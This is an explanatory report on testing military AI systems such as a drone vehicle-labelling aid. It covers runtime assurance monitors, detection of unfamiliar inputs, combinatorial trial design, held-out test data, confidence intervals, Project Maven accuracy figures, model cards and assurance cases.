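When engineers can't calculate a safe distance, they can set the threshold from data. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots of trouble ahead when engineers only partly know how the aircraft behaves. The researchers calibrate it on simulated flights using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate. The guarantee holds only as far as real flights resemble the simulated ones.

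#### Evidence from flight

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented recent flight test, in which a runtime assurance system named Guardrails supervised a human pilot on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a specified limit and a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. During the flight, it predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. When the limit is a minimum altitude, the safety margin is the aircraft's smallest height above that minimum on the predicted path, provided that the path ends in a state the aircraft can safely maintain. An aircraft 900 metres above the minimum that would lose 700 metres while pulling out of its dive has a margin of 200 metres.

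As the margin shrinks, Guardrails gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre. The blend is set by a number from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup manoeuvre replaces the pilot's commands. This lets the aircraft operate close to its limits, where an abrupt switch to the backup manoeuvre would keep interrupting the pilot.

The team flew 14 scenarios in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with limits on acceleration, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is encouraging, but even if the scenarios had been a random sample, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. The result should partly carry over to AI pilots, since Guardrails works the same way whatever the source of the commands. However, a neural network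 might produce sequences of commands that a human wouldn't think of trying.

Learned programs have flown the same aircraft under an older monitor. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, date from the late 1990s and did not change when engineers upgraded the aircraft to run machine learning models in 2022. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the AI dogfight tests. This reflects well on the AI, but the tests provide little evidence of how reliably pilots could disengage it, because none of them did.

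Developers can test a monitor better by introducing faults deliberately. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration by the aerospace company Collins. A neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route. Monitoring software predicted where each route would lead, compared the results with the other aircraft's predicted path, and selected one. In some trials, the team installed an intentionally defective network to see whether the software would reject its routes. Networks can also have such defects unintentionally. The paper reports that a mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found that it didn't turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance.

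#### What a monitor can miss

A monitor checks only what its designers specified. One that enforces a minimum height and a boundary won't stop a drone from flying around the wrong village if it stays within those limits. Nor will it react to a new kind of jamming unless the jamming pushes a measured quantity past a limit. The Department of Defense regards defining the safety boundary as a significant challenge in itself, because the boundary has many dimensions and the monitor has to check it in real time.

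A monitor that keeps a system within its safety limits can also prevent it from doing its job, for example by repeatedly sending a drone home before it finds any tanks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore uses simulated driving experiments to measure whether the vehicle can still complete its mission, how often the fallback takes over, and how often the monitor rejects good commands. Military testers could usefully take the same measurements.

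The monitor and fallback need their own tests. The Department of Defense, in its separate guidebook on AI-enabled systems, wants testers to verify that the monitor recognises in real time when the model isn't dependable, that control passes smoothly in both directions, and that the fallback performs the mission adequately. If the fallback is a person, testers must also check attention, fatigue and reaction time. For example, an analyst who has relied on the aid for three hours may be slow to start identifying vehicles without it. The department warns that the extra components can make it harder to find the cause of poor performance, so a system with runtime assurance may need more instruments than one without.

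Because the monitor is simpler than the component it supervises, engineers can sometimes prove that it is correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. It provides a proof that the monitoring program matched its specification, and test evidence that the program wouldn't crash or use too much memory or time. One of the monitors' jobs was to warn if a drone was about to switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. Such a proof can't show that the specification covers every danger. The monitor should also be independent of what it watches, because if both rely on one altimeter, a single fault can mislead both. In the NASA flight tests that Ancel (2024) describes, the safety software ran separately from the autopilot.

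### Flagging an unfamiliar input

Runtime assurance suits flight better than perception. A short program can check whether a drone is too low, but none can check whether a label is right. If one could, the army would use it instead of the aid. Designers can substitute an easier question and check whether a picture resembles those on which the developer trained and tested the model. If it doesn't, the aid can leave the vehicle unlabelled and ask the analyst to identify it. (How to show the analyst this doubt is a separate design problem.)

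Simple rules catch some unfamiliar inputs. The ground station has data on the drone's height, the date and often the weather, so it can warn that the aid has no test results for snow or for flights above 1,200 metres. These rules take little effort to write and test, but they cover only conditions that somebody listed, so they would miss a new kind of camouflage netting.

Other methods examine the picture or the model's response to it:

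- **Low scores.** The aid flags a picture if no label gets a high score. This costs almost nothing, but learned models can give high scores to things they have never encountered, because a classifier with six labels has to divide its score among those six.
- **Distance from the training data.** The model converts each picture into a list of numbers on the way to a label. Software compares that list with those of the training pictures and flags the picture if it is far from all of them. A tank under new netting may still produce numbers close to a lorry's.
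- **Disagreement.** The developer trains several models on the same data and flags pictures on which their labels differ. Five models need about five times the computing power, and they may all make the same mistake if they share a gap in their training data.
- **Sensitivity.** Software changes the picture slightly and checks whether the label changes, which is one of the tests that the Department of Defense suggests for a switching module. A model can still be consistently wrong.

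Cofer's list of tools for aviation includes Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Before deployment, engineers work out which small changes to the model's parameters would barely affect its answers on the training data. The software then estimates how much those changes would alter the answer to a new input. If the effect is large, the training data did little to determine the answer, so the input is probably unfamiliar.

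All these methods need a threshold, which involves the same trade-off as with the altimeter. If engineers set the threshold so that the aid flags 5 per cent of familiar pictures, video at 30 pictures a second will produce three false flags every two seconds, so the software would have to combine many pictures of a vehicle before flagging it.

The miss rate depends heavily on what is unfamiliar. In a trial with 200 sightings over snow and 200 of tanks under new netting, a detector might miss 10 of the first group and 140 of the second. Its overall miss rate of 37.5 per cent would describe neither condition. Similarly, a miss rate measured on one model with one set of unfamiliar pictures is a poor guide to the rate for a different model or set. Cofer gives no miss rate for the curvature method, and a buyer would still need one measured on its own model, with the kinds of novelty it expects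 to meet. The testers should choose the test pictures and keep them from the developer, who could otherwise tune the detector to recognise them.

A detector that flagged every unfamiliar picture would still miss some errors, because the aid gets about 5 per cent of labels wrong over desert by day, where every picture is familiar. A label without a flag can therefore be wrong. The detector could also flag many correct labels, since the aid may be right about many vehicles in snow, so a flag is only a reason to look again. Checks on single pictures also won't reliably catch drift, in which the season changes slowly and each day's pictures look much like the previous day's.

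## Measuring how behaviour changes across conditions

Once engineers have made a system testable, testers can measure how its behaviour changes with conditions. They list the factors that could matter, such as terrain, light, weather, range and enemy deception, and choose combinations to try. They run trials, estimate performance in each condition and use the estimates to map the operating envelope. The Department of Defense's manual requires test organisations to define the whole operational space and to give a rationale for the system's performance across all of it, although they usually have the resources to test only a small part.

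### How far performance can fall

The best-known figures are for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite pictures. York (2024), writing for the Kyiv Independent, repeats Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with Maven's figure falling to 30 per cent in snow. York gives no sample sizes. It is also unclear whether the soldiers' 84 per cent includes snow, where people may do worse too, so the gap between soldiers and Maven in snow could be smaller than these figures suggest.

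Those figures are out of date because vendors have since retrained the models. The newest figures, which also describe mostly earlier models, come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026. Manson told The Wire China that models which had become good enough over desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine the models couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one without its turret, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The scores began to recover after vendors retrained the models on new satellite pictures of Russian tanks. Manson gave no figure for ship detection, a more recent effort, but said that accuracy was still well short of what anyone would want.

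The type of equipment matters as well as the scenery. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an attempt to adapt Maven's models to run on drones, where automatic target recognition has not succeeded. One difficulty was fitting the software to many kinds of drone.

A system with low accuracy can still be useful if people check its output. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, yet during one raid it found a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using the wider Maven Smart System, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). But Manson told The Wire China that the early team found it hard to say whether the models were better or worse than people,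 partly because it had no measure of human performance for comparison. Testers can avoid this problem by asking analysts to label the same pictures as the software, under the same conditions and time limit.

An older case shows that a system's confidence scores may give no warning when its accuracy falls. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. An experimental program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly above, using data from another sensor, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," said Simpson, who blamed the training data. He was speaking in round numbers, and the 90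 per cent could mean either the average confidence score or the share of answers with a high score. Either way, an operator who relied on the scores would have accepted many wrong answers.

### Choosing the combinations

Simpson's account doesn't reveal whether the angle or the number of missiles caused the fall, because both changed at once. Four trials would have separated them: one missile and several missiles, each viewed from both angles. The same approach becomes expensive with more factors. For the vehicle-labelling aid, a short list might be:

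| Factor | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Desert, woodland, town |
| Ground | Dry, wet, snow-covered |
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, haze, rain |
| Range | 1, 1.5 and 2 kilometres |
| Deception | None, netting, cut branches |

Six factors with three values each make 3⁶, or 729, combinations. If each combination needs 20 separate sightings and a day of flying yields ten, testing them all takes 1,458 days, or about four years.

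Combinatorial testing, which the manual gives as an example of a modern test method, can greatly reduce the number of trials. In its most common form, testers cover every pair of values rather than every full combination. Six factors with three values each form 15 pairs of factors, and each of those has nine pairs of values (desert with dry ground, desert with wet ground and so on), which makes 135 pairs of values. One trial covers 15 of them. For example, a trial over snow-covered woodland at dusk covers woodland with snow, woodland with dusk, snow with dusk and 12 other pairs. A standard design with 18 trials covers each of the 135 pairs exactly twice.

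With 20 sightings in each trial, the 18 trials take 36 days. They give the testers 120 sightings at night, for instance, including 40 over woodland. The design is balanced, so the night trials include as much woodland, snow and rain as the day trials. If the aid does worse at night, the testers can rule out extra woodland as the reason.

The saving depends on assumptions that may not hold for a learned model, mainly that failures depend on no more than two factors at a time. Six factors have 540 three-way combinations, and 18 trials can cover at most 360 of them, so at least a third are not tested. Testers may therefore miss a failure that occurs only when a tank is under netting, on snow and in poor light.

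Pairwise testing comes from ordinary software, where a bad combination of settings will often fail every time, but a learned model usually fails only some of the time. If the aid misses half of all tanks under netting in the rain, a trial with one sighting has an even chance of showing no problem, so each trial needs many sightings.

The testers also have to choose the right factors and values. If they leave out the type of camera, the trials won't show whether the aid makes more errors with a new one. Three values also give only a crude picture of a continuous factor such as light. Daylight fades roughly a hundredfold during dusk, so a team that finds good results by day and bad ones at night needs further trials in between to find out where performance drops. Testers can't schedule conditions such as haze, so they often have to record video when the right conditions occur, feed it into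 the aid later, and accept some gaps in the design.

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends sequential testing, in which each round builds on the results of the last. After the 18 trials, the testers could spend most of their remaining days on the conditions where the aid is close to the required level, and few on those where it plainly succeeds or fails. They should decide in advance when to stop, because a team that keeps flying until the score passes 90 per cent can reach that score by luck, even if the aid's true rate is a little lower.

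This scheme works badly for enemy deception, because an average over three kinds of netting is of little use when the enemy will use whichever works best. The manual requires live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack, to cover evasion (disguising inputs to fool the model) and data poisoning. For the aid, testers could give a red team a week and a fixed budget to hide vehicles. They could then report the aid's lowest success rate against the team, along with the team's resources, since an enemy with more time might do better.

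### Keeping some data from the developer

Trials produce data, and who has seen the data affects what a score means. The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Who has it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer, with access for testers | Teaches the model; testers must not use it to evaluate operational performance |
| Validation | Developer, with access for testers | Comes from the same population as the training data; helps the developer choose settings |
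| Test | Developer and testers | Measures the finished model; both sides use the same data so that their results are comparable |
| Independent test | Testers only | Measures the model on cases that the developer has never seen, including unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs |

Testers withhold the independent set because a developer can fit a model to a test without meaning to. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the aid, each truly 90 per cent accurate, and tries them all on the same 200 pictures. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of them will score about 94 per cent on average, by luck. The developer will deliver that version and report 94 per cent, but it will score only about 90 per cent on new pictures.

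The independent set must have no instance in common with the other three. Read literally, this rule would still allow one frame of a video in the independent set and the next frame in another set, even though the two are almost identical. A model trained on one would probably get the other right without having learned much about tanks. Testers should therefore ensure that no flight, site or individual vehicle in the independent set also appears in the other three.

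A secret test set also becomes less useful as testers report results from it. If they tell the developer that the aid missed a lorry under a certain bridge, the developer can fix that case, and the picture then tests little except whether the fix worked. Reporting results by condition rather than by picture slows this down. Enlarging the independent set over time, as the manual suggests, also helps.

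Withholding data from the developer hurts the model more when there isn't much data. An army with only 40 sightings over snow has to choose between a better model and a better estimate of its performance. If it gives the developer all 40, the aid will probably improve over snow, but nobody can measure by how much until someone collects more sightings.

A withheld dataset can still be a poor test. The manual requires operational test agencies to define adequate testing, and it offers two possible measures without setting a threshold for either. One is how much the test data differ from the training data. If the two datasets are nearly the same, a high score mainly shows that the aid has memorised its training data.

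The manual's other measure is whether the test data contain the combinations of features that occur in the operational environment. Test data for the aid might include every kind of weather and every range from the list above, but only dry desert, daylight and vehicles without camouflage. Those data would contain 39 of the 135 pairs, or 29 per cent, and none of the pairs that involve woodland. The brigade going to a northern forest would learn more from the absence of woodland pairs than from the percentage. The count also treats a pair as present even if it occurs in only one picture, so testers should set a minimum number of pictures for each pair.

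### Estimating performance in each condition

Suppose the testers already have results for 600 vehicles over desert by day. They borrow a northern range for four days and add 40 sightings over snow, also by day. They have no night flights.

| Condition | Correct labels | Share correct | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 570 of 600 | 95% | 93–96% |
| Snow | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 52–80% |
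| Night | No trials | Unknown | Unknown |
| All trials together | 597 of 640 | 93% | 91–95% |

The intervals show how much the result could be due to chance. They are calculated using a method that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which includes every true rate reasonably compatible with the test results. For snow, the interval includes each rate p that differs from the observed rate of 0.675 by no more than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 40), which gives a range of 52 to 80 per cent. Over many such trials, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

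A simpler method puts the same margin on both sides of the observed rate, but it is unreliable near 0 and 100 per cent. If the aid had labelled all 40 vehicles correctly, the simpler method would give a margin of zero, even though 40 correct labels cannot rule out future errors. Wilson's method would give an interval of 91 to 100 per cent.

The pooled score of 93 per cent has a narrow interval but is nearly useless to the brigade. It is high because 600 of the 640 sightings were over desert. A unit that did a fifth of its daylight flying over desert and the rest over snow could expect about 73 per cent. A vendor could also raise the pooled score without improving the aid, by testing it over desert more often. The score doesn't measure performance at night, although a reader who saw only "93 per cent" might assume that it did.

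The intervals for desert and snow don't overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the snow may not be the cause. If the northern range is wooded, trees could be causing some of the errors, and the testers would need flights over woodland without snow to find out.

More flying would narrow the snow interval, but slowly, because halving the width takes about four times as many sightings. With 12 more days and the same success rate, the testers would have 108 correct labels out of 160 and an interval of 60 to 74 per cent. Dividing the results by label would widen the intervals, because 40 sightings spread evenly over six labels leave fewer than seven for each. That is too few to show whether the aid confuses tanks with lorries.

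Repeated sightings of the same vehicle also widen the interval. If the range had only eight vehicles and the drone recorded each five times, with a correlation of 0.5 between sightings of the same vehicle, the 40 sightings would provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval would be roughly 41 to 86 per cent. Borrowing more vehicles would narrow the interval more than flying extra circuits over the same eight.

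Testers need a rule for deciding which conditions belong in the operating envelope. If the brigade needs at least 85 per cent of labels to be correct, testers might include a condition when its whole interval is above 85 per cent and exclude it when the whole interval is below. Desert by day is then inside the envelope and snow is outside. The rule doesn't settle whether to include dusk if a trial there gives 18 correct labels out of 20, because the interval is 70 to 97 per cent, even though the observed rate is 90. Night remains outside until somebody tests it. A report to the brigade should distinguish conditions excluded for lack of evidence, such as night, from those excluded because of bad results.

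Testers who examine many conditions will get misleading results for some of them. If they calculate a 95% confidence interval for each of 20 conditions, on average one interval won't contain the true rate. A surprisingly good or bad result in a single condition is therefore worth retesting before anyone acts on it.

The aid's confidence scores, like its labels, need to be checked separately for each condition. If the average score over snow is 0.90 but only 67.5 per cent of labels are correct, the aid is overconfident there by 22.5 percentage points, even if its scores match its results over desert. In Simpson's example the equivalent gap was about 65 points. A check on pooled data could miss such a gap because the 600 desert sightings would outweigh those over snow.

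### Repeating runs

Some systems behave differently when the same situation is repeated. The aid mostly repeats its labels, so replaying one video ten times would add little to the estimate for snow. Testers need to replay only a few videos to confirm that the labels don't change.

A model's behaviour can also change between nearly identical inputs. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Manson, describes how Maven's first models in Somalia assessed each frame of video separately and detected an object in some frames but not in others. The marks on the screen flickered and distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software. A test that counted an object as found if the model detected it in any frame would have hidden this problem. If a vehicle is in view for 300 frames and the model labels it correctly in 180, testers should record that it identified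 the vehicle, that it did so in 60 per cent of frames, and how often the label changed.

Software that plans or steers may use random numbers, or react to tiny differences in timing, so one run of a scenario is only a sample of what it might do. A route planner that fails in one run out of ten has a 59 per cent chance of passing five runs in a row. Testers need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. (Agents that work in many steps have even more room to vary.)

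Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between more scenarios and more runs of each. A hundred scenarios with one run each give a better estimate of average performance than ten scenarios with ten runs each, but they can't show whether a failure came from the scenario or from chance. A sensible compromise is to run every scenario once, then repeat the most dangerous ones and any that the system failed.

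Results also vary because of chance in training. If the developer trains the aid five times on the same data, all five versions might score 95 per cent over desert while their scores over snow range from 60 to 75 per cent. A unit receives only one of these versions, so the testers should measure that one. They can still use the spread to estimate how much the results might change at the next update, and therefore how many trials the update will need.

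Testers should also measure the model's performance on the equipment the unit will use. Developers often compress a model or convert it to another format so that it fits on a smaller computer, and the manual requires evaluators to consider the effects. A compressed aid might score as well as before over desert but lose several points on distant vehicles in haze, where its margin for error was already smaller.

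### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce thousands of sightings overnight, including ones that would be dangerous or impossible to arrange. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends alternating between large numbers of simulated trials and small numbers of realistic ones. Testers use the simulated trials to search widely for weaknesses, then repeat some of the same cases in realistic trials to check the simulator's results. The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

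The testers compare the simulated and live results condition by condition. Suppose the aid labels 8,800 of 10,000 simulated vehicles correctly over snow. The interval around that 88 per cent extends less than a percentage point in either direction, but it describes only how the aid performs on simulated snow. In the 40 live sightings the aid scored 67.5 per cent, with an interval whose upper end is 80 per cent. The simulator is therefore too easy, and flying another 10,000 simulated missions wouldn't correct that.

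Agreement between the simulator and the live test is harder to interpret. If the simulator had given 75 per cent, the live result would be consistent with it, but equally consistent with 55. Forty sightings can show that a simulator is badly wrong, but they provide only weak evidence that it is accurate. The guidebook also advises comparing the spread of results as well as the average, since a simulator could match the average by making near vehicles too hard to detect and distant ones too easy. Showing that a simulator is accurate for snow by day doesn't show that it is accurate at night, when the camera and the shadows behave differently.

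Synthetic pictures raise a similar problem when developers use them for training. Defense One reports that researchers increasingly do this for military targets because real pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce. If the developer and the testers generate their pictures with the same software, the aid may learn the software's quirks, such as unnaturally sharp edges around vehicles, and then score well because the test pictures have them too. The manual requires test plans to define which data are real and which are synthetic. Testers should also find out which program made the synthetic training pictures, and preferably use a different one to make the test pictures.

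The guidebook warns that planning and steering software built to make decisions in real time may behave differently when a simulator runs faster than real time. Testers can run a sample of scenarios at both speeds and compare the results. If the results differ, testers can still use the fast runs to choose which conditions to try in flight, but not to estimate how often the system will fail there.

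## Reporting limitations, test status and confidence

The testers now have results for the vehicle-labelling aid over desert and snow, but the brigade can use only what the testers report. A commander deciding whether to rely on the aid over a northern forest in November needs a short report rather than a spreadsheet of 640 sightings. The report should cover what the aid is for, how well it works in each condition and what nobody has tested.

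### What a usable report contains

A report should give the system version tested and the trial dates, since a unit may be running newer software than the testers had. It should also state the intended use and any excluded uses that people might be tempted to try. If a report states only that an aid suggests labels to an analyst, somebody may later connect the aid to target-ranking software without realising that nobody has tested the two together.

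A report should give results separately for each condition, with the number of sightings and an uncertainty interval. It should also list untested conditions, because a reader who finds no warning about night flights may conclude that the aid works at night.

For each known failure, the report should describe any sign that would let an operator recognise it. An analyst who sees a label flicker between "tank" and "civilian lorry" has a reason to look again, but a wrong label that stays on the screen with a score of 0.95 gives no such warning, so the analyst has to know beforehand which conditions produce it. The report should also list open faults (defects the developer knows about but hasn't yet repaired) and events that would make the report invalid, such as a change of camera.

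A one-page report on the aid could look like this, with invented versions, dates and faults:

| Vehicle-labelling aid | Limits and test status, 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Version** | Model 3.1 with ground station software 7.4 and the standard day camera |
| **Trials** | February to May 2026, by the government test team, on vehicles and sites new to the developer |
| **Intended use** | Suggesting labels to an analyst, who checks each one before reporting it; drone at 800 to 1,200 metres |
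| **Excluded uses** | Reporting labels without an analyst's check; feeding labels to software that ranks targets or assigns weapons |
| **Desert, day** | 570 of 600 labels correct (95%, interval 93–96%). Meets the brigade's requirement of 85% |
| **Snow, day** | 27 of 40 labels correct (67.5%, interval 52–80%). Does not meet the requirement. The range was wooded, so trees may have caused some of the errors |
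| **Untested** | Night; vehicles under netting or cut branches |
| **Too little video for an estimate** | Dusk; woodland and towns without snow |
| **Known failures** | Wrong labels over snow. No reliable sign on the screen, because scores stay high (average 0.90) |
| **Open faults** | Headquarters may get no alert about a tank that keeps passing behind branches. Sign: the label appears and disappears. Report such tanks by radio. Repair due in version 3.2 |
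| **This report lapses if** | the model, camera or picture-sharpening program changes, or the enemy starts using new camouflage |

The advice for snow and for night is the same for now. The aid did badly over snow, so the brigade probably has to wait for a better model. The aid might do well at night, and a week's flying could show whether it does. If the testers got 66 correct labels out of 70 over desert at night, the interval would be 86 to 98 per cent, which is enough to include that condition in the operating envelope.

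### One set of results for three readers

The specimen would suit a staff officer planning a mission. An engineer repairing the aid needs much more, including the recorded video and logs for the 13 wrong labels over snow, to find the stage at which each error occurred. But if those sightings belong to the independent test dataset, the testers should give the developer only a summary, such as how many of the vehicles were half hidden.

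A commander needs to know how the system's limitations affect the mission. Over snow, the aid mislabels about one vehicle in three, though the true rate could be anywhere from one in five to nearly one in two. Analysts will therefore have to identify every vehicle themselves. If checking a label takes 20 seconds and identifying a vehicle unaided takes a minute, 180 vehicles will take three hours instead of one, and the commander may need to find more analysts.

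An operator needs a card that takes a few seconds to read:

> **Desert, day:** check the label, then report it.
>
> **Snow:** ignore the label and the score. Identify the vehicle yourself.
>
> **Any other condition:** we don't know how well the aid works. Identify the vehicle yourself.

The card leaves out the intervals because knowing that the figure for snow lies between 52 and 80 per cent wouldn't change what an analyst does. Its last line covers night, dusk and anything the writers didn't think of.

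Testers should try out the card as well as the aid. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires them to evaluate the instructions that users receive, and how well users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. For the aid, they could give ten analysts the card and some mixed video, then ask after each clip whether the card allows them to use the label. (Whether analysts under pressure would follow the card is a separate question.)

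### Model cards, data cards and system documents

Civilian developers already publish short documents of this kind. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), which presents a benchmark for software that writes model cards and data cards, Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 and Pushkarna and colleagues described data cards in 2022. A model card is a structured summary of a model's intended use, evaluation, performance and limits. A data card covers where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it represents. A data card for the aid might have shown that nearly all the training pictures came from desert ranges and only 12 contained snow. The brigade could then have expected trouble in the forest before anyone flew a trial.

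The manual requires a programme's test strategy, the document that sets out how testers will evaluate the system, to include a model card and a data card. The model card must describe the model's capabilities, limitations and relevant performance metrics for stakeholders. According to the manual's glossary, it should also include benchmark results under various conditions relevant to the intended use. The data card must describe how the developer collected, processed, used and secured the data.

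A programme could meet these requirements without giving operators any useful warning. Another paragraph of the manual instructs the programme manager to plan for documentation such as model and data cards "as necessary", which a hurried manager could take as permission to do little. The manual has no template for either card and doesn't mention untested conditions, open faults or an expiry date among their contents. Because a test strategy is a planning document, a card in it may predate the most informative trials. For the final test reports, the manual refers to the department's general rules and adds nothing specific to AI.

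Cards for individual models are also not enough to describe a system. The manual states that a system will probably contain several models, each with its own data, and requires testers to consider their combined results. Hand-written rules between the models also affect those results. Suppose the aid's classifier is right in 95 per cent of video frames, and a rule alerts headquarters only after ten "tank" labels in a row. If a tank is in view for ten frames and errors in different frames are unrelated, headquarters will be alerted only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), so an accurate model card for the classifier could still mislead a commander who relies on the alerts. Errors in neighbouring frames are usually related, so the real figure will differ, and testers have to measure it on the whole system.

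### How completely developers fill in the cards

Studies of civilian model cards have repeatedly found gaps in the parts that matter most to users. An analysis of about 32,000 cards from Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models, published by Liang and colleagues in 2024, found that information on evaluation and limitations was often missing or incomplete. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) summarises another early study, which examined how 256 cards dealt with ethics. The most common themes were behavioural risks, intended uses and ways to reduce risk. The study is more informative about what developers write when they discuss ethics than about how many never discuss it.

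More recent surveys have found similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face model cards. Over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60 per cent mentioned out-of-scope uses, and about 20 per cent discussed how to interpret the model's decisions.

The largest survey covered 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to compile an AI bill of materials for each model from its public pages. Technical limitations appeared in 16.74 per cent of these bills and a safety risk assessment in 9.76 per cent. Most of the models generate text. For the 1,082 that classify images, which are closer to the aid, the paper's figures give about 20 per cent for limitations and 4 per cent for safety risks.

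The survey may both understate and overstate what developers disclose. The program found no statement of intended use for any of the models, probably because of how it searched, since such statements are a standard part of model cards. But the survey also counted a field as complete even if it held only a placeholder. Practically every model had a description, but only 211 passed a check for meaningful content. Some developers disclose much more than average. Among models that named their datasets and linked to a research paper, 49 per cent disclosed technical limitations, compared with 7 per cent of those that did neither.

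Large AI companies are also less open than they could be. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Part of the fall is due to changes in the index, which added new companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter standards for several indicators. IBM's score suggests that commercial companies can disclose a great deal.

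Documentation is also thin for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

All these surveys cover public information about civilian products. Military cards may be more complete, because a contract can require them, or less complete, because few outsiders will see them. Buyers can still learn from the surveys to check what each field contains, because a document can have every heading and still list no limits.

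### Stating a trust level

A trust level is a judgement about how much reliance the test results justify. A rating such as "medium trust" is of little use on its own, because one analyst may think the label needs a quick check and another may think it is usually wrong. A clearer statement names the task, the conditions, the version and what the user may do. For the aid, it might read: "Over desert by day, an analyst using version 3.1 may report a label after checking it against the picture."

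The same results can support different levels of confidence for different tasks. Suppose the aid finds 95 per cent of tanks and labels 2 per cent of civilian lorries as tanks. On a road with 100 tanks and 1,900 lorries, it will label 95 tanks correctly and call 38 lorries tanks, so only 71 per cent of its "tank" labels will be right (95 ÷ 133). That may be acceptable if each label only prompts an analyst to look, but it would be far too low for a commander who wanted to fire artillery at anything labelled "tank".

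The level of trust also depends on who suffers the consequences of an error and whether anyone can correct it in time. Test results can't settle these questions, so testers shouldn't set trust levels alone. They can state how often the aid is wrong, but the commander has to decide how many errors are acceptable for the mission. A good report separates the measured error rate from the commander's judgement, so that a commander with a different mission can use the same measurement to reconsider that judgement.

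### An assurance case for desert, and why it fails for snow

An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind a trust level so that other people can check it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a version in which engineers divide a claim about the system into smaller claims and support each with evidence and an argument. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, but people often leave it out because they think it is obvious.

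Suppose the main claim is that the aid is reliable over desert by day, which the brigade takes to mean that at least 85 per cent of its labels are correct. The argument is that the aid will probably reach 85 per cent on the mission if it reached that figure on vehicles new to it, in conditions like those of the mission, and if the unit has the same version. This table sets out the smaller claims, the evidence for desert, and what happens when someone tries to reuse the case for snow.

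| Smaller claim | Desert by day | Snow by day |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% of labels are correct | 570 of 600 correct, interval 93–96% | **27 of 40 correct, interval 52–80%** |
| The test pictures were new to the model | A trusted agent found no overlap with the training pictures | Same check, same result |
| The trials resembled the mission | Same camera, heights and types of vehicle | Same camera and heights, but only one range and four days |
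| The unit has the version that the testers used | Version stamps match | Version stamps match |

The case for snow fails on the first line, and good evidence on the other lines can't make up for that. For night, the first line would be empty, so the claim would be unsupported but not refuted. The case for desert could also fail in future if the enemy began to cover vehicles with new netting, because the trials would no longer resemble the mission and the 570 correct labels would be weak evidence of how the aid would perform.

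A careless argument can hide a failure even when all the evidence is accurate. For example, a programme office might claim that the aid is "reliable by day" and cite the pooled result of 93 per cent, which is well above 85. The office would be wrongly assuming, without saying so, that the mix of conditions on the mission resembles the mix in the trials, which were nearly all over desert. A reviewer who asked for that argument in writing would soon notice the problem.

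The Pentagon's AI office and MITRE have proposed a process based on such cases. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard main claim that a system "operating within its defined scope" will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers then plan how to support the claim, collect evidence through repeated assessments and keep the case up to date after fielding. The aid could qualify if its scope were limited to the desert by day. The assurance would no longer apply when the drone reached the snow, so somebody has to tell the operators where the scope ends.

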